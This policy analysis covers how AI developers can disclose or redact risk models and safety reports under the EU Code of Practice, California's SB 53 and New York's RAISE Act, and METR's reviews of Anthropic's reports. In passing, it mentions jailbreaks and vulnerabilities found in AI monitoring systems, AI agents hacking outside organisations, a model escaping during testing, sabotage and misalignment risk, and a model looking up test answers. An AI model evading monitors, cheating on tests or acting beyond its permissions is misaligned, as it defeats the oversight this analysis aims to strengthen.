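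Even a few words describing a safeguard's weakness may be immediately useful to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues distinguish safeguards, such as monitoring systems that catch particular violations, from alignment practices, which shape how an AI model behaves in general. They argue that describing alignment practices will generally not expose specific vulnerabilities, but describing a particular monitoring system could. Unlike the other kinds of hazardous information, a description of a weakness may become harmless once the developer has fixed the weakness and checked that the same trick doesn't work elsewhere.

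A developer has a good reason to keep test questions private. The questions and model answers may be dangerous in themselves, and publishing even harmless questions can spoil a test because later AI models may train on them. However, a reviewer still needs to know whether the AI model had already seen the questions. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that researchers and two AI policy groups supported the California law before the Ninth Circuit by warning, among other things, that undisclosed training data can conceal this kind of contamination.

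A risk model can also be hazardous when every fact in it is public, because its builders may have saved an attacker the work of gathering and ranking scattered facts. McCaslin and colleagues mention a related concern, attention hazards, in which a report draws the wrong people's attention to something they might have overlooked.

### Structure and parameter values

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop gave another reason for preferring to share structure: raw parameter values transfer less well from one setting to another. A hospital can learn very little from a 5% success rate for attacks on small firms, but it could reuse the formula with its own numbers. Outsiders are also most likely to find a large error in the structure. Someone who saw the ransomware formula with every number removed could still notice that it leaves out attackers drawn in by AI, an omission worth €10 million.

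However, the participants thought that disclosing a model's structure could cause harm. They supported sharing higher-level insights widely but reserving detailed scenarios, parameters or structural components for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that different audiences could receive different threat models, depending on their security clearance or legal mandate.

Sometimes a risk model's structure is more sensitive than its numbers. If a team discovers a new combination of steps that leads to serious harm, a diagram of those steps would reveal the discovery even with every probability deleted, while an attacker would learn almost nothing from the probabilities alone. By contrast, the stages in a ransomware model come from MITRE ATT&CK, which is public, but a figure for how often attackers get past a particular safeguard may be worth protecting.

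Publishing the names of a risk model's steps together with their probabilities can be more dangerous than publishing either alone. Suppose an attack has four steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the whole attack succeeds 1.2% of the time. If the developer publishes each step's name next to its probability, an attacker learns which step is most likely to fail, and so where he needs the most help. If it publishes only the four probabilities, readers can recalculate the 1.2% but can't judge whether 0.2 is reasonable. If it publishes only the names and the total, readers can look for missing steps but can't check the arithmetic. If the developer publishes the names and probabilities in separate places, it should shuffle one of the lists so that attackers can't match them by order.

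It is better to judge a passage by what a hostile reader would learn from it that he couldn't easily find elsewhere than to make all structure public and all parameters private. That rule is too crude, because some dangerous diagrams would be published and the €2 million figure taken from the insurance claims would be hidden.

### Does openness help attackers or defenders?

Advocates of openness can point to outsiders who found problems developers had missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. The testers found ways round them, including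 universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat the safeguards on almost any topic), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

These are good examples of outside scrutiny, but the testers had private access. The examples show that developers should let skilled outsiders examine safeguards, but provide little evidence about whether developers should publish the designs. If Anthropic had posted the details of its monitoring system online, criminals could have looked for the same vulnerabilities.

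The argument for publication has to rest on the defenders who don't get private access. The firms in the ransomware example can't protect themselves against a change in attackers' methods if they never hear of it. McCaslin and colleagues argue that published evaluation results can give other people time to prepare and develop defences. Under private access, the developer also chooses its own critics.

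Whether to publish a detail depends largely on whether attackers or defenders can use it faster. If firms can respond by installing an update or keeping better backups, it helps to tell thousands of them which step of an attack AI has made easier. If a defence would take years to develop, attackers probably gain more from a detailed description than defenders do. In both cases, defenders rarely need the most dangerous details. For example, a small manufacturer needs to know that AI has made phishing messages more convincing, but it doesn't need the prompt that produces the best ones.

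Secrecy can also fail, because documents leak and attackers discover weaknesses for themselves. If a safeguard works only while its design stays secret, the risk model depends on that secrecy, and the assumption needs its own entry in the register. In the ransomware example, suppose that a leak would raise the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.4, and so the yearly losses from €12 million to €28 million. With a probability *p* that the design has leaked by the start of the year, the expected loss is

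€12 million + *p* × €16 million

This reaches the developer's €15 million limit when *p* is about 19%. If a leak could plausibly be that likely, the secrecy of the design is a key assumption, and the developer should tell reviewers so, even if it can't show the design to all of them.

### A procedure for withholding a passage

A developer who wants to withhold something should have to answer five questions in writing. The table shows two invented answers. In the first, the security firm had guessed that half of attempts use the AI model, and the team has replaced that guess with a calculation from the developer's own usage logs. In the second, testers have found a way round a safeguard.

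| Question | Customer figures | Weakness in a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| What harm would release cause? | Competitors would learn which industries and countries the developer's customers come from | People could get help with attacks that the AI model normally refuses |
| What is the smallest passage that causes it? | The table of customers by industry and country, but not the result of 0.5 | The two sentences that describe the method |
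| Who can safely see it? | The auditor and the regulator, under a duty of confidentiality | The staff who are fixing it and a government AI safety institute, on a secure system |
| What will everyone else read instead? | "About half of attempts, calculated from our usage logs, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.7" | "Testers found a weakness. If attackers also found it, the estimate would rise from €12 million to €14 million" |
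| When will someone review the claim? | After twelve months, or when the developer next publishes customer figures | When the fix is in place, and after 90 days at the latest |

The answer about harm should name who would do what with the information. "Commercially sensitive" and "security reasons" are too vague. A senior manager should sign the claim, as at the NRC. If nobody can describe the harm, the developer should release the passage to whoever was due to receive the document. The developer can use the same five questions under the confidentiality rules in the EU, California and New York, although those rules will affect what it has to submit.

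Finding the smallest passage can take some arithmetic. Suppose that the developer wants to hide the 0.5 itself, but publishes the €12 million and the other four parameters. Any reader can then divide 12 by 24 and get it back:

€12 million ÷ (400 × 0.05 × 0.6 × €2 million) = 0.5

Rounding a published figure only partly hides a withheld one. If the developer gives the estimate as "€10 million to €15 million", readers can still work out that the missing share is between about 0.42 and 0.63. The developer must also withhold or blur a second number, or accept that the share isn't secret. Someone outside the team should try to recover each withheld value before publication.

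The third answer should name particular people or organisations, because "trusted parties" could mean anyone, and include at least one reviewer independent of the developer. If the information is too dangerous to show even the regulator's ordinary staff, a few people with the right clearance can read it on the developer's premises. If nobody outside the company may see it, the developer can't claim that anyone has checked the part of the estimate that depends on it.

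The substitute text should preserve whatever matters for the decision. Blacking out both sentences about the weakness would protect the method equally well, but readers would assume that the safeguards had no known problems. With the substitute, they know that the estimate could rise by €2 million and still be under the limit. The developer should check whether admitting to a weakness would prompt attackers to look for it. If so, the developer can delay the sentence until the fix is ready, as long as the regulator has the full version in the meantime.

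When a developer can't tell whether a passage is hazardous, it should withhold the passage and schedule an early review, because it can publish later if the fear proves groundless but can't recall the passage from the internet. The review date is essential because hardly anyone will notice a passage that has stayed secret for too long. If the date passes without a new signed justification, a trade secret claim should lapse automatically. A claim about hazardous information should instead go to the independent reviewer, because letting it lapse could make a working attack public.

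## Who sees what under the EU Code of Practice

A developer can use those five questions to decide what it would like to withhold, but the law partly determines what it can withhold. The most detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under that chapter, the regulator receives the developer's reports almost in full and the public receives at most a summary, but neither is guaranteed to receive the calculation behind a risk estimate.

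### A voluntary code under a binding law

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, and the Code fills it in. Independent experts prepared the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

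Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, can therefore ask signatories for more than the Code lists if the Act gives it the power to.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Most of the 21 probably don't make AI models advanced enough for the Safety and Security chapter to apply. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover only 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement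 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which also has the full text.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate AI models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it can also recall an AI model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

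Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

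Two of the recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, had been in the news because their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. The Euronews story, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raises the question of whether the Act covers an AI model that escapes while the developer is still testing it. In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how they had changed their risk assessments since the incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). A company would struggle to answer that question well without a change log like the one in the ransomware example.

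None of these accounts mentions a request for a risk model's formula or parameters, and the published guidance doesn't help much with them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the part of the Code on who within a company is responsible for managing risk and includes a detailed checklist. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent for risk modelling, where developers need it more.

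### What each audience gets

The Code uses two main documents. A Safety and Security Framework describes how a developer manages systemic risk in general, and a Safety and Security Model Report covers one AI model or several closely related ones.

| Audience | What it gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside the company, and outside ones where appropriate | The information they need to judge whether the company manages risk adequately (Measures 8.1 and 8.2) | No fixed date |
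| Outside evaluators | The AI model, its specification, test sets and past results, as appropriate, after agreeing to protect any commercial secrets (Appendices 3.4 and 3.5) | Before release; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations |
| AI Office, automatically | The Framework, unredacted (Measure 1.4) | Within five business days of the company's approval |
| AI Office, automatically | The Model Report, with no redactions except those that national security law requires (Measure 7.7) | By the day of release |
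| AI Office, on request | Detailed descriptions of the AI model, the products it is part of, its evaluations and its safeguards, plus records of processes and key decisions (Measure 10.1) | The descriptions for at least ten years after release; no stated period for the rest |
| The public | Summaries of both documents, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk (Measure 10.2) | No deadline |

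Outside evaluators test the AI model, and nothing in Appendix 3.5 entitles them to see the risk model. In the ransomware example, they could check the score of 30 out of 40 without learning that the developer had turned it into a multiplier of 1.6. A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it looks early for qualified ones, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

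After release, developers have to give another group of independent evaluators free access to the AI model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators can publish what they find, and the developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The Code doesn't entitle them to see the risk model either.

The Model Report is due by the day of release, and a developer that submits it that day leaves the AI Office no time to object before customers can use the AI model. The developer may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report at once. Under Measure 7.7, the interim report has to explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the test results or the risk estimates, so the AI Office may go about three weeks without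 most of the evidence for that explanation.

Developers have to update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to think that their justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable AI models, with some exceptions. Each update includes a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the change. The changelog rule is a good one, but it covers the report and not the spreadsheet or code behind it.

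Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, may give less detail in the Model Report "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations and use simpler management structures, but they can't redact the report. The exception depends on company size, but a company with 100 employees could train a very dangerous model. It would be reasonable to let such a company shorten its descriptions but not leave out parameters, since listing the five in the ransomware example takes a page or two.

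### The least a developer could report

The €12 million a year in the ransomware example is probably too small to be a systemic risk. But signatories have to assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks in every case, and the calculation would be much the same with bigger numbers. Suppose the developer in the example wants to tell the AI Office as little as possible. The table compares what a reviewer would need with what the Code expressly requires in the Model Report.

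| What a reviewer needs | What the Code expressly requires |
|---|---|
| The score of 30 out of 40, and how testers got it | All relevant evaluation results, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any comparison with humans |
| The share of attempts that use the AI model, 0.5 | An explanation of assumptions and uncertainties about how people would use the AI model |
| The multiplier of 1.6 and the experts' answers | Nothing specific |
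| The formula | A description of the results of the risk modelling |
| The estimate of €12 million | An estimate, which can be a word such as "moderate" |
| The €15 million limit and how close the estimate is to it | A detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin |
| The conditions that would make the estimate invalid | The foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |

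The Code's requirements are strong for the tests and the decision, but weak for the risk modelling that connects them. The Code defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. A diagram of the steps in a ransomware attack could meet that definition without including any numbers. Developers must use "state-of-the-art" methods, but that adds little while researchers disagree about what the state of the art is.

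Under Measure 3.4, the risk estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. Examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. Allowing verbal ratings is defensible for risks such as AI-assisted bioweapons, because nobody has good data on them and a precise figure would imply more certainty than there is.

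A reviewer can't recalculate a rating such as "moderate". If one team's risk model gives €12 million and another's gives €22 million because it counts attackers drawn in by AI, both teams might still report "moderate", and the AI Office wouldn't know that they disagreed. The Code doesn't require developers to record the rule that produced their ratings, but those that use ratings should at least do so, for instance by stating that "moderate" means €5 million to €15 million a year. A reviewer could then see that the second team had applied the rule wrongly.

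The risk estimate may not determine the decision. Developers have to define tiers of systemic risk in terms of what the AI model can do, and Measure 4.1 allows but doesn't require them to add risk estimates. The developer in the example could set its tier at 35 solved exercises out of 40, score 30, and release the AI model. It would have to take the €12 million into account, but the Code doesn't specify how.

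The Code is stricter about forecasts than about risk estimates. When a developer estimates in its Framework when it will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier, it must justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. Applying the same wording to risk estimates would have closed much of the gap.

### Reproducible tests

The Code uses the word "reproducibility" only for model evaluations. The glossary defines it as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate, reproduce or improve on them. In the ransomware example, this covers only the evaluation result of 30 out of 40.

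Even for tests, developers have several ways to show reproducibility. They can have independent parties repeat or review the work, or securely give the AI Office adequate amounts of data, code and documentation. They can also point to their use of public interfaces, technical standards and tools. That use is weak evidence by itself when a test's questions are secret, because a standard tool doesn't help anyone who lacks the questions. A developer might still argue that it is enough, because the glossary joins these examples with "and/or".

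The most concrete requirement is in Measure 7.3, which calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also include any transcripts that matter for understanding the risk, and supply a sufficiently large number of further samples if the AI Office asks. This goes further than STREAM's sample question in one respect, because random sampling prevents the developer from picking flattering examples.

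Five is not many, though. Suppose, as before, that the AI model looked up the answers to 4 of the 40 exercises, and that there is one transcript for each exercise. The probability that five random transcripts include none of those four is

(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 57%

With five sample transcripts, the AI Office would therefore miss the cheating more often than not. It would need 17 for a better than 90% chance of seeing at least one case. Five are enough to show what kind of test it was, but the AI Office should then ask for more.

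### Can the AI Office demand the calculation?

A developer that reports only "moderate" might still have to hand over its spreadsheet if the AI Office asks. The best argument for this in the Code is the opening of Measure 7.3, which requires the results of the risk analysis "and any information relevant to understanding them". The list that follows begins with "including", and the glossary treats such lists as a minimum. A reader could hardly understand an estimate of €12 million without the numbers that produced it. The signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

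Under Measure 10.1, developers also have to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office. In the ransomware example, choosing the median over the mean surely counts as a key decision, because the mean would have exceeded the limit.

Separately, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask developers for the documentation that the Act requires or "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance. This wording comes from the Commission's *Article 91* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, which marks no changes from the Digital Omnibus, the recent package of amendments to the Act. The law firm Orrick (2024) reads the power to request information as covering risk assessments. The Commission can fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

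A reluctant developer could point out that Measure 10.1's list of detailed descriptions omits the risk model, which would have been easy to add, and that the Code calls for documentation in proportion to the risk. If a developer may express its estimate in words, it can also argue that the formula isn't "necessary" for judging whether it has complied.

If the developer has already done the calculation, the AI Office would probably win this argument. The Act obliges developers to assess systemic risks, and a regulator can hardly judge an assessment by its conclusion alone. The Code is only a way of showing compliance, so a gap in it shouldn't limit what the Commission can request under the Act.

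However, a right to ask doesn't help if no calculation exists, as when five managers agreed on "moderate" in a meeting, or if the developer didn't keep it. In Measure 10.1, the ten-year rule comes directly after the list of detailed descriptions and before the paragraph on processes and key decisions. On a narrow reading, it covers only the descriptions, so the developer must keep the description of its 40 hacking exercises for ten years but may delete the spreadsheet at any time. (Records of serious incidents have their own five-year period.) Developers also don't have to keep the processes and decisions in one place. They may compile them when the AI Office asks, and by then the person who chose the median may have left.

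The Commission could fix most of this by adding the risk model, with its formula, parameters and sources, as a fifth item in the first list in Measure 10.1. Until then, the AI Office could achieve nearly as much by asking for the acceptance test's package soon after each release, while the team still remembers what it did.

Under *Article 92*, if the information the AI Office receives is insufficient, it can test the AI model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may also request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. With that access, it could check the score of 30 out of 40 directly, but it would have to convene its own panel to check the figure of 1.6.

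An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised in Uuk's newsletter, strengthened the case for using these powers. It argued that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The EU should also be able to verify risk estimates, which are probably harder to check than either.

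### Could an outsider get a Model Report?

Developers send their documents to the AI Office through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's guidelines for developers. Officials must keep the contents confidential under *Article 78* (Future of Life Institute), which requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. An exception covers the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

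Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* also requires the authorities to secure the data and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a leak, but it can leave the developer with the only copy of a risk assessment that somebody wants to examine years later. *Article 78* also allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees enough confidentiality. Such agreements could let two regulators compare their findings on the same AI model.

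The public may still be able to see a Model Report. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that the EU institutions hold, including those that companies have sent them. A researcher could ask the Commission for the Model Report on a particular model, and the Commission would normally have 15 working days to reply.

The Commission must refuse to disclose a document if doing so would undermine public security, an exception that would cover instructions for defeating a safeguard. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only some passages fall under these exceptions, it must release the rest.

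How much a researcher got would depend on whether the Commission had to justify each passage it withheld. For some kinds of file, such as those on mergers and state aid, the EU courts let it presume that disclosure would do harm, without examining every document. The Commission might claim the same presumption for Model Reports, particularly if it had opened an investigation. But in 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against PTC Therapeutics, a drug company trying to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report. The court held that the agency didn't have to presume that the whole report was confidential, and that the company should have explained specifically how releasing each disputed passage would harm it.

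A Model Report resembles a clinical study report in that a company writes it about its own product, a regulator relies on it, and the public bears the risk. By that comparison, a researcher should be able to get at least the general argument and the well-known parameters, such as the €2 million from insurance claims. The comparison is imperfect because drug regulators approve a product before it goes on sale and the AI Office doesn't. No court seems to have decided a case about a Model Report, so a researcher who asks for a report now can expect a refusal, an appeal and a long wait.

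### What signatories have published

A member of the public who doesn't want to go to court depends on the summaries that developers publish under Measure 10.2. The summary of a Model Report should include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards. The developer may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to mark or explain what it removed. It also makes the first judgement about whether a summary is necessary, and it doesn't have to publish one for an AI model that is about as safe as one already assessed.

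Several signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publish their safety frameworks anyway and release reports with their major AI models. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code days before enforcement began. But developers started publishing such documents before the Code existed, and it is often unclear whether a document is meant to be the summary under Measure 10.2. Readers therefore can't tell how much longer the AI Office's version is. Each summary should state which version of the Model Report it summarises and which sections it leaves out, since this would reveal no secrets.

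### California and New York

By contrast, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, concentrates on publication. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier AI model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of that risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, a threshold far above the harm in the ransomware example.

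| | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a regulator automatically get the full text? | Yes, for the Framework and the Model Report | No, although the state receives summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
| Must the developer publish a version? | Only if and insofar as necessary | Yes |
| What may it remove from that version? | Passages that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | Passages whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws |
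| Must it explain the gaps? | No | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows |
| How long must it keep the full text? | No express period for the Model Report | Five years for the redacted information |

California's rule on redactions is better. A developer who removes the two sentences about a weakness in a safeguard must describe the kind of information removed and justify removing it, so readers at least learn that the missing text concerns safeguards rather than, say, a list of customers. But the EU handles the regulator's copy better, because in California nobody outside the company routinely compares the published text with the original. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably obtain the original in an investigation, but would first need a reason to start one.

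Neither law requires a risk model that outsiders can recalculate. A Californian developer can summarise its assessment in a paragraph, and the five-year rule covers only what it wrote and then redacted, so it doesn't have to keep a formula that was never in the document.

New York came closer, at least on testing. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. The new version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, appears to omit the replication requirement.

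California's legislature passed a nearly identical requirement in August 2024, in a bill called SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It is a pity that New York lost the rule too, although its version had a limited reach. Third parties had no right to see the records. The requirement also covered the testing procedure, so someone who obtained the records could have repeated the 40 hacking exercises but not the step from 30 solved exercises to a multiplier of 1.6.

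## Redacting a risk report and having the redactions checked

Neither the EU Code nor California's SB 53 tells developers in detail how to mark a redaction. A developer that wants readers to be able to judge what is missing should mark each removal in place, state the ground for it, summarise what it removed, and say whether the conclusion depends on it. In the ransomware example, part of the public report might look like this:

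> We estimate that our AI model adds €12 million a year to ransomware losses, which is below our limit of €15 million. Criminals attempt 400 attacks a year and use the AI model in half of them. Without AI, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim €2 million. Our expert panel estimates that AI assistance multiplies the success rate by [R1]. R1 replaces one number, which we redacted as a trade secret because a competitor could use it instead of paying for its own panel. The number is the median of seven experts' answers, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.4. Our conclusion depends on it, because the estimate would reach our limit if the number were 1.75.

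As with the NRC's brackets, the mark shows readers where text was removed. It also implies that nothing else was removed, but only someone with both versions can confirm that.

Developers will probably be most tempted to skip the question about the conclusion. If the risk model has numbers, this question is the same as asking whether the withheld value is a key assumption. The multiplier is a key assumption, so the answer here is yes, and readers learn much more from the figure of 1.75 than from the "yes" alone.

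R1 follows all of this advice and still fails, because the rest of the paragraph gives the number away.

### Working out a hidden number

Readers can recover the multiplier from the published figures just as they could recover the share of attempts that use the AI model. Without AI, the 200 AI-assisted attempts would cost victims €20 million a year (200 × 0.05 × €2 million). The AI model's contribution is that sum times the multiplier minus one, so

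multiplier = 1 + 12 ÷ 20 = 1.6

If the developer rounds the total to "€10 million to €15 million", readers can still work out that the multiplier is between 1.5 and 1.75, a much narrower range than the experts' 1.1 to 2.4. Even "below €15 million" shows that the multiplier is below 1.75, and the developer must disclose at least that much to show that it met its own limit.

The developer could hide a second parameter, such as the share of attempts that use the AI model. Readers would then know only that share × (multiplier − 1) = 0.3. If they think the share is between 0.3 and 0.7, the multiplier could be anything from about 1.4 to 2.

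This protection can disappear with the next publication. Suppose that the developer later releases version 1.2 of the estimate, €20 million, and explains that it has added 50 attacks a year that AI makes possible. Those attacks must account for the extra €8 million:

50 × 0.05 × multiplier × €2 million = €8 million

The multiplier is therefore 1.6, and the share is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. A reader can work out either secret value only by combining the two totals.

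Whoever checks the redactions before publication should therefore try to recover the withheld values using every related figure already public, including figures in earlier versions and reviewers' reports. In this example, the developer should stop withholding the multiplier, because the total matters far more to readers than the multiplier does to competitors.

### METR's four criteria

Anthropic's published risk reports mostly rate risks in words, so they contain little arithmetic that readers could work backwards to recover what was redacted. The fairness of the redactions is therefore a matter of judgement, and since 2025 Anthropic has asked METR, the evaluation organisation, for its opinion.

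The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its own safety policy. The report concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's AI models would act against the company's intentions in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the draft both with and without the proposed redactions and asked it to comment publicly on four points. The table summarises the findings in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

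| Criterion | What METR had to judge | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The nature and extent of the redactions | Fairly small. They covered details of data filtering and training, differences between generations of AI models, and the status of internal research. Anthropic had marked all of them in place |
| Justification | Whether it agreed with the stated reasons | It did. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity |
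| Balance | Whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency | They did. Publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or made things worse |
| Materiality | Whether any redaction mattered to its disagreements with the report | Two sets of details mattered to its assessment of the report's claims |

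The material redactions concerned how much more capable one AI model was than another. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, nor Opus 4.1 than Opus 4. The evidence included an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation that would produce the same performance if algorithms hadn't improved. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence. The final report discloses that Anthropic had shared the estimate for Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed, but it doesn't reveal the estimate or the details.

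That was an improvement, because METR told readers that it had seen the evidence. But METR couldn't directly verify the estimate of effective compute, so on one of the most important redactions, the public still had to rely on Anthropic's word that the evidence was accurate.

METR also advised Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if the evidence turned out differently. This would have made materiality easier to judge. In the ransomware example, a reviewer can calculate the critical value, 1.75, but in a verbal argument she has to guess what would change the conclusion unless the developer states it.

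### The reviews of March and May 2026

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR could read five passages that were missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It considered several of the supporting claims weak, and would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

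Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions. METR recommended the first review to readers because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Other reviewers should also publish a review of each version they receive. If METR had reviewed only the final version, outsiders could not have seen which weaknesses the developer fixed after a reviewer found them.

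In May, METR reviewed part of a different Anthropic report, on whether the company's AI models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The report had no specific redactions, but it relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR didn't review the decision to leave that evidence out. A report with no marked redactions can therefore withhold more than one with several. To prevent this, a standard should count omitted evidence as a redaction whenever the conclusion relies on it, and require the developer to mark it the same way.

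METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of information that emerged after the AI model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the AI model had automated any key field of research.

Anthropic's case relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the AI model, and the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake is minor, but readers of the summary couldn't have found it. They also couldn't have told from "METR agrees" that METR thought the argument had failed. A reviewer should say separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the published evidence supports it.

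### Four companies in one report

In May METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might begin to operate without permission. In a single sentence on redactions, METR stated that, except where the report explicitly noted otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions.

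This kind of statement is useful to readers because they can look up the noted exceptions and stop worrying about the rest. However, it doesn't show how much each company removed. That matters more in a joint report, since readers will compare the companies. If one company lets METR describe an embarrassing incident and another has a similar one removed, the more open company looks worse.

METR could reduce this problem by asking every company the same questions and publishing a table of which answers each company withheld. If three companies allow an answer to be published and the fourth refuses, readers can judge that refusal for themselves. Companies might then refuse to take part, which is a serious risk while participation is voluntary.

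### Examples that changed the reviewers' view

By October 2026 Anthropic had a new risk report, dated August, and METR staff reviewed its section on AI models acting against the company's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic maintained, but mainly because the AI models weren't capable enough to do much damage. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

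The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its AI models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions made the case for the report's conclusion look stronger than it was, but they didn't reverse the conclusion.

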